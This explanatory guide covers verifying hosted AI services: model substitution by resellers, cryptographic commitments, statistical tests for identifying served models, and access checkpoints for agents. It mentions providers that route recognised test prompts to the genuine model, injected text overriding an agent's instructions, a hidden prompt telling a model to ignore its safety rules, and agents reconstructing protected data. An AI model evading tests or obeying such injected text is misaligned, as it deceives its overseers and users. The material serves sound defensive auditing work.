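# How to verify that an AI service run by someone else keeps its safety commitments

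## The parties, the promises and the tools of verification

An AI service is a model that somebody else runs. The customer sends text over the internet and gets back text or an action, such as an edited file. The provider operates the service and controls its machines, software and settings. A safety commitment is a promise about how the service will behave or how the provider will run it. For example, a provider might promise to serve a particular model and no cheaper one, to delete conversations after thirty days, or to screen every answer for instructions on making weapons. The verifier is whoever checks these commitments, and may be a customer, an auditor, a regulator or another program. Verifying a service means collecting evidence that the provider keeps its commitments, when the verifier cannot go into the data centre and look.

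In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) urged AI developers to make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that evidence can show to be more or less likely. They grouped ways to check these claims into institutions (such as outside audits), software (such as audit trails) and hardware (such as secure chips).

### One request, from the customer to the model

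Suppose an insurance clerk asks an AI office assistant to summarise a claimant's medical file. A small software firm, the agent operator, built the assistant around someone else's model. The firm's software assembles a prompt from its standing instructions (the system prompt), the clerk's request, the file, and perhaps the results of a database search. It sends the prompt to a reseller, which offers many companies' models through one account. The reseller picks a host, a company with the machines to run the model. The host loads the weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, and computes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The answer returns by the same route.

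| Party | What it sees | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Its own request, the answer, the bill | Its own request |
| Agent operator | The request, the documents, the tool results, the answer | The system prompt, the documents and tools, the choice of service |
| Reseller | The full prompt and answer in readable form | The host, the model, the prompt, the answer, the reported model name and usage |
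| Host | The prompt as it arrives, and the whole computation | The weights, their numerical precision, the sampling settings, the filters, the logs |
| Model's developer | Nothing, if another company hosts published weights | The original weights and the recommended settings |

Some services have fewer links. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 studies on the security of such services, describes three arrangements besides the chain with a reseller. In the first, the customer calls the provider's public interface directly. In the second, the weights run in an environment that the customer controls or audits, as is common in finance, healthcare and government. In the third, machines with different owners each run part of the model.

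Encryption protects each connection from eavesdroppers, but the reseller sits between two connections and decrypts the request before forwarding it. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *What the Middleman Delivers* that the reseller can therefore alter the instructions, choose another model or edit the response, and that the customer usually cannot see what it forwards. If several intermediaries handle a request, a faulty answer may show that something went wrong without showing where.

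Much of this discretion is ordinary business. *Provider Routing*, the documentation of the large reseller OpenRouter, explains that the company picks a host for each request by price, speed and reliability, with some randomness among the good candidates. By default it allows backup hosts and hosts that may store the customer's data. Customers can restrict the numerical precision of the weights (lower precision costs less and slightly changes the answers), but they have to ask for it. OpenRouter puts its traffic at 100 trillion tokens a month across more than 60 hosts. A customer who tests the service with fifty separate questions may therefore be testing a mix of several companies' machines, and the mix may differ the next day.

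### What the customer gets back

The customer receives the text and a few other fields, such as the model's name and a token count. Whoever answers the request fills in those fields. Some interfaces also return log-probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each token. These are much more informative, but providers have a decent reason to withhold them. Zhou and colleagues report that researchers used such outputs to recover one layer of OpenAI's production models for less than $20, after which providers restricted those features.

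Asking a model what it is does not reliably identify it. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) learned at best the model family and developer this way. Questions about size or precision succeeded less than 5% of the time, and a system prompt telling the model that it was Meta's LLaMA often produced that false answer.

Other promises leave no trace in the text. As Wu and colleagues note, a reseller can keep a copy of every conversation and still return perfect answers. A customer therefore cannot test a promise to delete data by questioning the service.

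Stronger methods exist, but they need the provider's help. Zhou and colleagues counted 20 defences against a dishonest provider or intermediary, and customers could adopt six of them on their own. Five of those only disguise what the customer sends. The sixth checks what the provider serves by comparing a sample of its answers with those from a trusted copy of the claimed model.

### Where the trust goes

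A check's root of trust is the party or component that must be honest or sound for the check to mean anything. Verification "without trusted operators", as the goal is sometimes described, is achievable only in the narrow sense that the verifier can rely on something else instead of the provider's word.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor whose hardware should keep out even the machine's operator. Cai and colleagues observe that it shifts trust from the provider's honesty to the integrity of the hardware manufacturer. That may well be a good trade, since a chip maker has less to gain from cheating any one user. But it leaves a gap, because knowing which program a reseller runs does not establish how that program routed a particular request, as *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) points out.

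When a verifier compares a service with a reference copy of the model, the copy is the root of trust. If the model's weights are published, the verifier can run the copy itself. Only the developer and its partners have the weights of a closed model, so Wu and colleagues compared resellers with the official services and had to assume that the official accounts were sound. Such a comparison can expose a reseller whose service differs from the official one, but it can't show whether the developer keeps its own promises.

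An audit depends on the auditor's competence and independence. Several parties can repeat a computation and accept the majority's answer, but this fails if one owner secretly runs most of them. A contract with penalties depends on a court, evidence the court will accept, and the provider having money within the court's reach. The verifier should ask what each method's root of trust is and whether anyone would notice if that root failed.

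### Careless, cost-cutting and malicious providers

Model substitution means serving a different or altered model under the advertised name. According to *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), it may result from misconfiguration, cost control or misrepresentation. These causes correspond roughly to three kinds of provider, and a check that exposes one kind may miss another.

A careless provider intends to keep its promise but makes a mistake. Users of Moonshot AI's Kimi models, whose weights are public, complained to the company about odd benchmark scores. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of these cases to misused decoding parameters, the settings that control how the software picks each token. Further testing found widespread differences between Moonshot's own hosting of the models and other companies' hosting.

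Developers make such mistakes with their own models too. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a bug that sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, so a verifier testing the same model through Google would almost certainly have found nothing. Anthropic's own evaluations did not capture the degradation users were reporting.

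Besides carelessness, deliberate choices can have bad side effects. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort of Claude Code, its programming assistant, because the interface seemed to freeze while the model worked. The weights stayed the same, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). In April Anthropic added a system-prompt instruction to make answers shorter, then removed it four days later after finding that it hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. A check of the weights would not have detected either change. The verifier therefore cares about the whole configuration, meaning everything that determines a service's behaviour: weights, precision, system prompt, tools, sampling settings, and guardrails (separate checks that screen a model's inputs, outputs or actions).

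A cost-cutting provider breaks its promise knowingly, to save money. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers, found a service sold as GPT-5 whose answers carried the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. A provider can cheat less obviously by sending some requests to the real model and the rest to a cheap one. It will presumably hide its cheating only while hiding it costs less than the cheating saves.

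A malicious provider adapts its behavior to the check. Cai and colleagues describe one way to do this, in which the provider compares incoming prompts with known test questions, sends any matches to the genuine model, and uses a cheaper model for everything else. They present this as a way to save money, so the line between malicious and cost-cutting providers isn't sharp. A provider might also have a goal other than saving money, such as inserting a hostile command into one answer in ten thousand. Fifty random test questions would have about a 0.5% chance of producing such an answer.

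Verifiers can rarely tell from the evidence which kind of provider they are dealing with. If a service scores below the official model, the cause could be a wrong setting, a swapped model, or a fallback that the terms of service openly allow.

### Hashes, signatures, cryptographic commitments and trees

A hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, and for a good function nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that give the same one. Under SHA-256, a common standard, the word "hello" gives a string beginning 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one beginning 185f8db3. A verifier who knows the hash of a published model can check a copy of several hundred gigabytes by hashing it and comparing 64 characters. But the verifier has to compute the copy's hash or trust whoever did, because a provider can report the right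 string while running a different file.

Hashes work better for checking files than for checking a model's answers, because even a tiny difference produces a complete mismatch with an ordinary hash. Cai and colleagues ran two small models locally with random sampling switched off and compared the outputs with those of commercial hosts on 100 questions. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because of tiny numerical differences in hardware and software.

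A digital signature shows who issued a message and that nobody has altered it since. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public one. In a toy version of RSA, a standard scheme, the public key is the pair (33, 3) and the private key is 7. To sign a message whose hash is 4, the signer computes $4^7 \bmod 33 = 16$ and attaches 16. Anyone can then compute $16^3 \bmod 33 = 4$, which matches the message's hash. If a reseller changes the message so that its hash becomes 5, the two values no longer match. Real keys run to hundreds of digits, since anyone can factor 33 and work out the 7. A signature from the model's developer would expose a reseller's edits, but it would not prove that the signed statement is true, and it covers only the fields the signer included.

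A cryptographic commitment is a short value that binds its maker to some data without revealing it. Suppose a provider has screening rules that it doesn't want attackers to read. In January it joins the rules to a long random number, hashes the result and publishes the hash. After an accident in June it gives the rules and the number to an investigator, who recomputes the hash. If the two hashes match, the provider did not rewrite its rules after the accident. The random number prevents guessing. Without it, if the secret were just "yes" or "no", anyone could hash both words and compare the results with the published hash. The commitment doesn't show whether the provider ever applied the rules.

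A Merkle tree extends this to long lists. For a log with four entries, A, B, C and D, the provider hashes each entry, then hashes the A and B hashes together, does the same for C and D, and hashes those two results into a single root, which it publishes. To prove that C is in the log, the provider supplies C, the hash of D, and the combined hash of A and B. The verifier recomputes the root from these and compares it with the published one. The proof discloses no other entry, and it stays small because it needs only two supporting hashes for four entries and twenty for a million. Zhou and colleagues describe a system, CoIn, that uses such a tree to check how many hidden reasoning tokens a provider bills for. However, a tree can't reveal a request that the provider never logged.

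### Statistical tests

When exact comparison fails, the verifier has to work with probabilities. Cai and colleagues set the problem up with a null hypothesis, the assumption that the provider is honest:

$$H_0: P_{\text{actual}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{spec}}(y \mid x)$$

The hypothesis is that, for the prompts $x$ that the user sends, the service produces each answer $y$ as often as the specified model would. The verifier collects answers and rejects the hypothesis if they would be too surprising if it were true. The test's false-positive rate is how often it rejects the hypothesis when the provider is honest, and its power is how often it does so when the provider is dishonest.

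Suppose the claimed model answers 90% of certain questions correctly and a cheaper substitute answers 70%. The verifier asks 20 questions and raises an alarm if 15 or fewer answers are correct. An honest provider triggers the alarm about 4% of the time, and one that always uses the substitute triggers it about 76% of the time. If the provider uses the substitute for a random half of requests, its accuracy rises to 80% and it triggers the alarm only about 37% of the time. Asking more questions would improve detection but cost more. Raising the threshold to 16 would also catch more dishonest providers, but it would increase the false alarm rate to about 13%.

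Even a 4% false-alarm rate can mislead when cheating is rare. Among 100 providers of whom five always substitute, the test flags about four of the five and about four of the 95 honest ones, so only about half of its alarms are correct. That rate holds only if honest services behave identically. Cai and colleagues warn that differences in the software that runs a model can cause false results even at a reputable host.

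In simulations by Wu and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna replaced some or all of the answers from the more expensive GPT-6 Astra. Their test flagged 4.0% of runs when Luna supplied a quarter of the answers, 77.7% when it supplied half, and all of them when it supplied every answer. It flagged none of 1,000 runs that compared official Astra answers with each other. Wu and colleagues do not treat that zero as a general false-positive rate, because the runs repeatedly drew from the same two collections of answers. They also call the detection figures optimistic, because they chose the questions partly based on which ones Luna and the other substitutes got wrong.

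## Deciding what must be verified

Suppose a hospital group wants to buy an AI agent that answers patients' messages. The agent will handle one million requests a month, moving appointments, explaining how to prepare for a scan and passing urgent cases to a nurse. It was built by a small operator the hospital group doesn't know, using another company's model. The seller promises "a leading medical model with robust safety filters, so your patients never receive dangerous advice".

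Nobody could check that promise as it stands. Before trying to make the promise checkable, the hospital group can reduce the number of things it has to check.

### Limits the customer enforces itself

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes *least privilege* as the rule that a program should have only the access it needs for its stated job. An agent that reschedules a hospital's appointments needs access to the calendar but not to psychiatric notes. If the hospital's systems block the agent from changing prescriptions, the hospital no longer needs to verify the operator's promise that the agent won't try.

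These limits have to sit outside the agent. An instruction in the system prompt relies on the same model that reads the patients' messages, and text hidden in a message can talk the model out of following it. An ordinary access credential is more robust but often covers far more than the job requires. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, put a checkpoint between the agent and the customer's systems instead. At the hospital it would work roughly like this:

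1. The agent asks for a patient's record.
2. The checkpoint establishes which agent is asking, without relying on anything the agent writes, and works out which record and fields the request concerns.
3. It applies the data owner's rules, which set the most that any agent may do, and then the rules for this agent, which can only narrow them.
4. It refuses the request, holds it for a decision by someone outside the agent, or passes it on, perhaps cut down to one patient.
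5. When the record comes back, the checkpoint removes the fields that the agent shouldn't see.

Millstone and colleagues tried this with four models on simulated versions of two office systems, Jira and ServiceNow. They counted a failure whenever protected data reached the agent, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden change went through. Over 3,621 trials, the failure rate in the main comparison fell from 57.6% to 0.2%. The share of requests the agents fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%. But the share of tasks completed both usefully and safely rose by about 22 percentage points, so presumably an agent could have finished some of the lost work only by breaking the rules. The researchers work for Redpanda Data, which runs a production version of the checkpoint. The numbers would probably be different for a hospital's systems.

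Filtering out protected data doesn't stop an agent from inferring it. In four trials, the agent's answer contained an exact protected value that it had never received but had reconstructed from other information. A hospital agent that can't see diagnoses could still guess one from a patient's appointment at the cancer clinic.

The hospital can also limit how much an agent does. In *AgentCap* (2026), an agent must present a token with each call, and a gateway checks the token before forwarding the call. The token fixes the approved action, the resource, an expiry time and the number of calls allowed. An agent may delegate its token to a helper, but the helper's token can't allow more calls or expire later than the original. The hospital could issue tokens that each allow one message to one patient, so that a malfunctioning agent couldn't text ten thousand people. It could also cap the request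 rate. One million requests a month averages about 23 a minute, so a cap of 200 a minute would allow for busy mornings and still stop a runaway loop.

Writing the rules is harder than enforcing them. An ordinary program does a fixed job, but a language model can do many, so it is hard to list in advance what access it needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* describes this as an unsolved problem, and adds that fine-grained rules suit agents with well-defined tools better than agents that click through a screen. The hospital should therefore prefer an agent that calls a "move appointment" function to one that operates the booking screen. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, named privilege escalation (a program gaining more access than anyone intended) among the risks when it announced joint guidance on AI agents with five partner agencies.

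These limits do not control what the operator does with data it legitimately receives, or ensure that the agent's advice is good. The hospital still depends on the operator's promises for both.

### Five kinds of claim

A *claim* is a safety commitment restated precisely enough that evidence could show it to be false. It helps to sort claims by the kind of evidence they need.

| Kind | Example at the hospital | What could establish it | What could refute it |
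|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | This model, at this precision, writes every reply | Hardware evidence of the loaded program; recomputed answers | Replies that differ from a reference copy's by more than chance allows |
| Process | The guardrail screens every reply before it goes out | Proof, tied to each reply, that the guardrail ran | One delivered reply that the guardrail never screened |
| Property | At most 1 reply in 10,000 is harmful | A large random sample of real replies, up to a stated confidence | Too many harmful replies in such a sample |
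| Absence | The operator never trains a model on patient data | Restrictions that make the act impossible; thorough inspection from inside | One instance of it |
| Conduct | The operator reports incidents within 24 hours | Nothing in advance; a record of past behaviour makes it more plausible | One incident that the operator knew of and kept quiet |

Operators sometimes offer evidence for one kind of claim as if it supported another. Proof that a guardrail ran doesn't establish a low rate of harm, because a guardrail can screen every reply and still let dangerous ones through. A low rate of harm last month also doesn't show that the guardrail was running.

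A single bad reply disproves a claim that bad replies never occur, but not a claim that they are rare. The hospital should decide which claim it wants from the operator, since the operator can't honestly promise the first for free-form text.

Testing is least suited to absence claims, such as a claim that the operator makes no undeclared use of data. The hospital could plant a fictitious patient with a unique telephone number and see whether anyone calls it. A call would be strong evidence of a breach, but the lack of one would show very little, because the operator might have used the data in a way that never leads to a call. Tests that find no hidden behaviour also show very little if only a rare phrase triggers it. The hospital does better to withhold the data where it can, which again depends on the limits at the checkpoint.

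Conduct claims concern the future. An operator that hides incidents looks the same as one that has none, so the hospital needs a source of information that the operator doesn't control. Complaints from the hospital's patients would do, if somebody compares them with the operator's incident reports.

### Service integrity

Of the five kinds, identity has the most exact definition in the research literature. Zhou and colleagues call it *service integrity* and combine it with honest billing. Let $M^*$ be the model that the customer contracted for and $S$ whatever actually answers the requests. Service integrity over a set of requests $\mathcal{X}$ requires

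$$\forall x \in \mathcal{X}: \quad D(S(x), M^*(x)) \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad c(S,x) = \pi(\tau_S(x))$$

In the first condition, $S(x)$ and $M^*(x)$ are probability distributions over complete outputs, since a model can answer the same request in different ways. $D$ measures the distance between the two distributions, using a measure the parties agree on in the contract. The tolerance $\epsilon$ allows for harmless numerical differences between machines. In the second condition, $\tau_S(x)$ is the number of tokens the service actually used, $\pi$ is the published price formula, and $c(S,x)$ is the amount billed.

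For example, suppose a patient asks about a mild fever, and the contracted model advises rest 90% of the time and a doctor's visit 10% of the time. The service advises rest 84% of the time and a doctor's visit 16% of the time. One common measure, total variation distance, is half the sum of the differences, here (0.06 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.06. If the contract sets $\epsilon$ at 0.02, the service is in breach. No single reply could reveal this, because the contracted model gives both answers too.

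The outputs in the definition include the hidden reasoning tokens that some models produce, which customers pay for but don't see. A provider that pads this reasoning violates the first condition even if it counts and bills every token correctly. The definition must also hold for all $x$, so a provider that treats even one request in ten thousand differently violates it.

The definition leaves out much of what the hospital cares about. A provider that faithfully serves a dangerous model satisfies both conditions. The definition also refers to a model, but the hospital is buying an agent, so $M^*$ should stand for the agent's whole configuration, including its prompts, tools and guardrails.

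### Who can deploy which defence

Zhou and colleagues compared 50 defences for all kinds of AI services. Customers or application developers can deploy 20 of them on top of an unmodified service, but the provider has to build the other 30 into the model or the software that runs it.

Twenty of the 50 protect against the provider itself, and customers can adopt only six of those on their own. Ten of the other 14 rely on cryptography or special hardware, and all ten need the provider's cooperation. They are eight protocols for computing on data that the provider can't read, one system for proving mathematically that a computation was done correctly, and processors with built-in isolation. Only two of the eight protocols have run on models with at least seven billion parameters, and a seven-billion-parameter model is small by current standards.

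If the hospital wants hardware evidence or access to logs, it therefore has to ask before signing, while the operator still wants the sale. It can't count on getting them later through regulation. Zhou and colleagues examined seven groups of standards and laws, including the EU AI Act, and found none that requires providers to let customers verify which model handled a request or how many tokens it used.

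### Binding a claim to a configuration

Every claim about an AI service applies to a particular configuration, and the model's name doesn't identify which one. With ordinary software, a security notice can specify version 1.4.2, and a hash can identify the exact file. A hosted AI service assembles its configuration when a request arrives, and the provider can change the parts without changing the name.

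Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, give this problem a vocabulary. An identifier $i$, such as a model name, *resolves* to a configuration $s$. It is *stable* over a context $C$ (a period, a region, a group of users) if

$$r(i;c) = s \quad \text{for every observation } c \in C$$

A claim is *bound* if its identifier is stable throughout the context in which people will rely on the claim. An unbound claim may be true of the tested system, but nobody can tell whether it applies to the system they are now using.

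In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o unusually flattering and agreeable, and the company reversed the change within four days. The service kept the name GPT-4o throughout, and researchers who had tested it a few days earlier had no way of knowing whether their results still held.

Even a dated model name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, may not refer to a single fixed configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis tested this with the system fingerprint, a field that OpenAI returned with answers on one of its interfaces and described as identifying the configuration behind them. Over two months in 2026, they sent the same prompt with the same settings to six model names, four of them dated, and collected 69,600 fingerprints. Answers from the most stable name, a dated one, carried 37 different fingerprints, and the most common of these appeared in only 18.8% of its answers. Answers from the least stable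 name carried 223 different fingerprints.

These numbers rule out the fingerprint as a stable reference, but they don't show that the model's behaviour changed 37 times. OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the field covers, and a new fingerprint might only reflect different hardware. The company has since deprecated the field.

The hospital can do better in its contract:

1. List the parts of the configuration: weights, precision, system prompt, document search, tools, guardrails, sampling settings, serving software and hosting company.
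2. Have the operator supply a hash of each part that it can disclose and a cryptographic commitment to each part that it wants to keep secret.
3. State the context, for example all live traffic from this hospital group during the contract year.
4. Say which changes end a claim. A new system prompt or guardrail should trigger fresh tests. A replacement server need not, if the outputs stay within $\epsilon$.

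If the underlying model is closed, the operator can't hash its weights. It can only name a dated version and pass on any change notices the developer sends. The hospital should record that this part of the claim isn't tied to specific weights, since what it learns from testing the model today may not hold next month.

A list of hashes also doesn't show that the operator is running what it listed. Ristea and Mavroudis consider two ways to check. Attestation (a signed statement from the hardware about which program it loaded) would expose any change in the parts it covers, but the provider has to set it up. Behavioural fingerprinting, in which an outsider compares the service's answers with earlier ones, needs no cooperation from the provider, but it gives only a probability, and a provider that recognises the test questions can tune its answers to match.

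### Published safety frameworks

The hospital may not be able to count on the company behind the underlying model having already made checkable commitments. Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies for handling catastrophic risks such as AI helping someone make biological weapons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

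Those totals also cover matters such as how companies organise their boards, so the individual criteria are more useful here. No company scored above 10% for setting measurable thresholds for its safeguards against misuse. The researchers' example of such a threshold is "jailbreak success rate must be <1%", where a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its own rules. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for numerical thresholds on dangerous capabilities, and phrases like "meaningful uplift" were common. An outsider can't refute a claim that a model provides no meaningful uplift unless someone has defined how much uplift counts as meaningful.

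Promises to stop are similarly weak. Under xAI's framework, the company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks are "material and unjustifiable". xAI could leave the system running through almost any event without breaking that commitment. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a threat, so whether Meta must act depends partly on what its competitors have released.

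Some commitments are much closer to being checkable. Naver's framework provides for evaluations every three months, or sooner if performance increases sixfold. Anyone with access to the evaluation records could check their dates against the three-month schedule.

Frameworks also change, so a claim that relies on one needs a version number, just as a claim about a model does. xAI's February 2025 framework committed the company to outside testing of its safeguards, but the August version omitted this commitment. Google DeepMind dropped a numerical example, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, from one of its thresholds. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally, though it publicly explained why.

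There is a case for keeping these documents imprecise, because nobody yet knows which safeguards will work against capabilities that don't exist, and a precise promise can turn out to be wrong. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also scored documents rather than behaviour, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. Still, the hospital can't take its acceptance levels from these frameworks and has to write its own.

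### Three claims for the hospital

The operator promised "a leading medical model with robust safety filters, so your patients never receive dangerous advice". "Leading" and "robust" have to be cut because no evidence could refute them, and "never" because no amount of testing could establish it. That leaves three promises, about which model runs, a filter and results. The levels below are illustrative, and another hospital might reasonably choose others.

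**Identity.** *The configuration listed in the contract produces every reply to this hospital group's patients, except for backup replies that the operator labels as such, which may not exceed 0.1% of the month's total.* Each month the hospital compares a sample of unlabelled replies with replies from a reference copy. The test must have at most a 1% chance of flagging an honest operator and at least a 95% chance of detecting one that uses another model for a tenth of its replies. Over twelve monthly tests, an honest operator would still have about an 11% chance of at least one false alarm, so an alarm should lead to a second test rather than immediate cancellation. An operator that uses another model for only one reply in a thousand would probably escape detection. The contract still forbids this because evidence of it might turn up some other way.

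**Process.** *The operator screens every reply before delivery, using the guardrail it cryptographically committed to.* If the hospital can run the guardrail itself, it should, and it then won't need to verify this claim. If the operator won't hand over its rules, the hospital's gateway holds each reply until it receives a signed record with the hash of the reply, the guardrail's version and its verdict. The acceptance level is zero replies delivered without a valid record. The signature shows only that the operator vouched for the screening. Showing that the screening took place would require proof from hardware. As a partial check, an auditor who is allowed to see the rules can rerun the guardrail on 1,000 past replies. If more than one verdict differs from the record, the operator has to explain why.

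The property to verify is that at most 1 in 10,000 delivered replies is harmful. The hospital counts a reply as harmful if two clinicians independently conclude that following it could injure the patient or delay urgent care. At one million replies a month, this limit permits 100 harmful ones. A limit of 1 in 100,000 would still permit ten, and the hospital would need a far larger sample to confirm it. The hospital samples real replies at random, because the operator could otherwise choose flattering ones, and accepts the claim only if the sample supports it with 95% confidence.

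An average can also hide much worse results for one group of patients. If 2% of the messages (20,000) are in Spanish and all 100 harmful replies are responses to those messages, 1 in 200 replies to Spanish speakers is harmful even though the service as a whole meets its target. The hospital should set a limit for each large group of patients as well as for the total, and pay for the extra sampling.

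## Checking from outside which model is being served

To check the identity claim, the hospital needs to compare the operator's replies with those of a reference copy every month. It can do this without the operator's cooperation, because it only needs to send questions and read the answers, as any customer can.

The hospital could give the service a standard exam and compare the score with the published one. This would expose a much worse substitute, but many cheaper substitutes are not much worse than the original. A common way to save money is to quantise a model, which means storing its weights at lower numerical precision. When Cai and colleagues gave Llama-3-70B a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the original scored 78.2% and an 8-bit version scored 77.8%. They also trained classifiers to tell original from quantised models by their writing. Across four models, the classifiers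 were right about half the time, no better than chance, although similar classifiers tell unrelated models apart with about 98% accuracy.

A model can give many answers to the same question, and an exam score discards most of the information in them. More sensitive checks compare the whole spread of answers.

### Model equality testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a two-sample test, a standard statistical method for deciding whether two collections of data come from the same distribution. The verifier proceeds as follows:

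1. Choose a set of prompts, say 25, that resemble the intended use.
2. Send each prompt about ten times to the service and ten times to the reference copy, with the same sampling settings.
3. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which they have the same token or character. This count is the *string kernel*, a measure of how similar two strings are.
4. Combine the counts into a single number for the gap between the two collections.
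5. Work out how large the gap would be by chance if the two models were the same, and raise an alarm if the real gap is larger.

The gap in step 4 is an estimate of the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}} = \bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\,\bar{k}_{PQ}$$

Here $\bar{k}_{PP}$ is the average similarity between two reference answers, $\bar{k}_{QQ}$ is the average between two answers from the service, and $\bar{k}_{PQ}$ is the average between a reference answer and an answer from the service. If both collections come from the same model, a mixed pair should be about as similar as any other pair, and the gap should be close to zero.

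Suppose the prompt is "What should I do about a mild fever?" The reference copy answers "rest now" three times and "rest today" once. The service answers "call now" three times and "call today" once. A pair of answers scores one point for each position where the words match, so two "rest now" answers score 2, while "rest now" and "rest today" score 1. The six pairs of reference answers score 9 in total, an average of 1.5, and so do the six pairs from the service. The 16 mixed pairs score 10 in total, an average of 0.625. The gap is therefore 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 × 0.625 = 1.75.

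To judge whether 1.75 is large, the verifier uses a permutation test. If the service were honest, the labels "service" and "reference" would be interchangeable. So the verifier pools the eight answers, splits them into two groups of four in all 70 possible ways, and computes the gap each time. Only two splits reach 1.75: the real one and the same one with the groups swapped. Every other split gives 0.58 or less. An honest service would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time, which is below the usual 5% limit, so the verifier rejects the hypothesis that the models are the same.

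Now suppose only half of the service's answers recommend calling: "rest now", "rest today", and "call now" twice. The gap falls to 0.08, and 46 of the 70 splits give a gap at least that large. Four answers are far too few to detect this difference. With hundreds of answers, there are too many splits to try, so the verifier tries perhaps 1,000 at random and sets the threshold at the gap that only 5% of them exceed.

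Gao and colleagues simulated services that had quantised a model or watermarked its output (made it statistically recognisable as machine-written). With 250 answers from each side, the test had a median power of 77.4%. It was weaker when comparing characters instead of tokens, which is often necessary because many services return only finished text. With characters, the test detected a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B every time but an 8-bit version in only 7% of trials, barely above the false-positive rate. It detected a model from another family every time and the larger Llama-3.1 70B in 75% of trials. It could also detect a model trained further on computer code, even though the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

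In summer 2024 the researchers tested 31 endpoints (each one model offered by one host), covering four Llama models and nine companies. They accepted either full precision or 16-bit as an honest configuration, and counted an endpoint as deviating only if its answers differed from both. Eleven deviated, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's. All the endpoints from Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed. (The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI.) The services have had two years to change, so these results are weak evidence about the companies today.

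The audit was also cheap, with the most expensive single test costing $0.93 and a full set of three tests on the cheapest endpoint costing less than $0.02. But the test couldn't show why an endpoint deviated. When asked to continue a bibliography entry, Perplexity's Llama-3 8B gave the same publisher and year in all three published examples, while the reference copy varied. Gao and colleagues say this suggests a less varied distribution of answers. A changed sampling setting could produce that even if the weights were the same.

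### One answer per question

Few ordinary customers ask the same question ten times, so a provider could notice such a test. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that sends each question to the service only once and uses questions from real conversations. The extra work falls on the reference copy, which the verifier runs on its own machine:

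1. Send 100 questions to the service, once each, and generate 100 answers to each question with the reference copy.
2. Score every answer, including the service's. At each token, the reference copy ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that the answer used. An answer consisting only of the copy's first choices scores zero, and unusual wording raises the score.
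3. For each question, find where the service's answer falls among the 100 reference scores, as a fraction between 0 and 1, breaking ties at random.
4. Check whether the 100 fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the service runs the claimed model, its answer is simply one more draw from the same distribution, so it is equally likely to land anywhere among the reference answers. If it runs something else, its answers will tend to cluster, for example near 1 because the reference copy finds their wording odd. Zhu and colleagues measure the unevenness with the Cramér–von Mises statistic. Let $r_1 \le \dots \le r_n$ be the fractions in order of size, and let $e_i = (i - \tfrac{1}{2})/n$ be where the $i$-th one would fall if they were perfectly even. Then

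$$\omega^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (r_i - e_i)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

With five questions, perfectly even fractions would be 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If the service's fractions are 0.12, 0.35, 0.48, 0.71 and 0.94, $\omega^2$ is about 0.02, far below the 5% threshold of roughly 0.44. If they are 0.81, 0.88, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, $\omega^2$ is about 1.09, and the verifier rejects the claim.

Zhu and colleagues tested this against providers that used a substitute for anywhere from none to all of their answers, and averaged the detection rate over that range. For 4-bit versions of three small models, the average was between 39% and 64%, somewhat better than model equality testing when each test was allowed 100 calls. For 8-bit versions it was 13% or less, and model equality testing did about as badly. Both tests did much better when the provider had added a hidden system prompt telling the model to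 ignore its safety rules, with the new test averaging between 86% and 90%.

Comparing text can easily flag a host that has done nothing wrong, as two examples from the same research show. Model equality testing flagged the Mistral model on Hugging Face's service in every trial because each answer was missing a single space at the start. After the researchers restored the space, the rate fell to 21%. They also ran one Llama model on two kinds of Nvidia chip. Their own test flagged a difference in 9.4% of trials and model equality testing did so in 14.2%, though both had a nominal false-positive rate of 5%.

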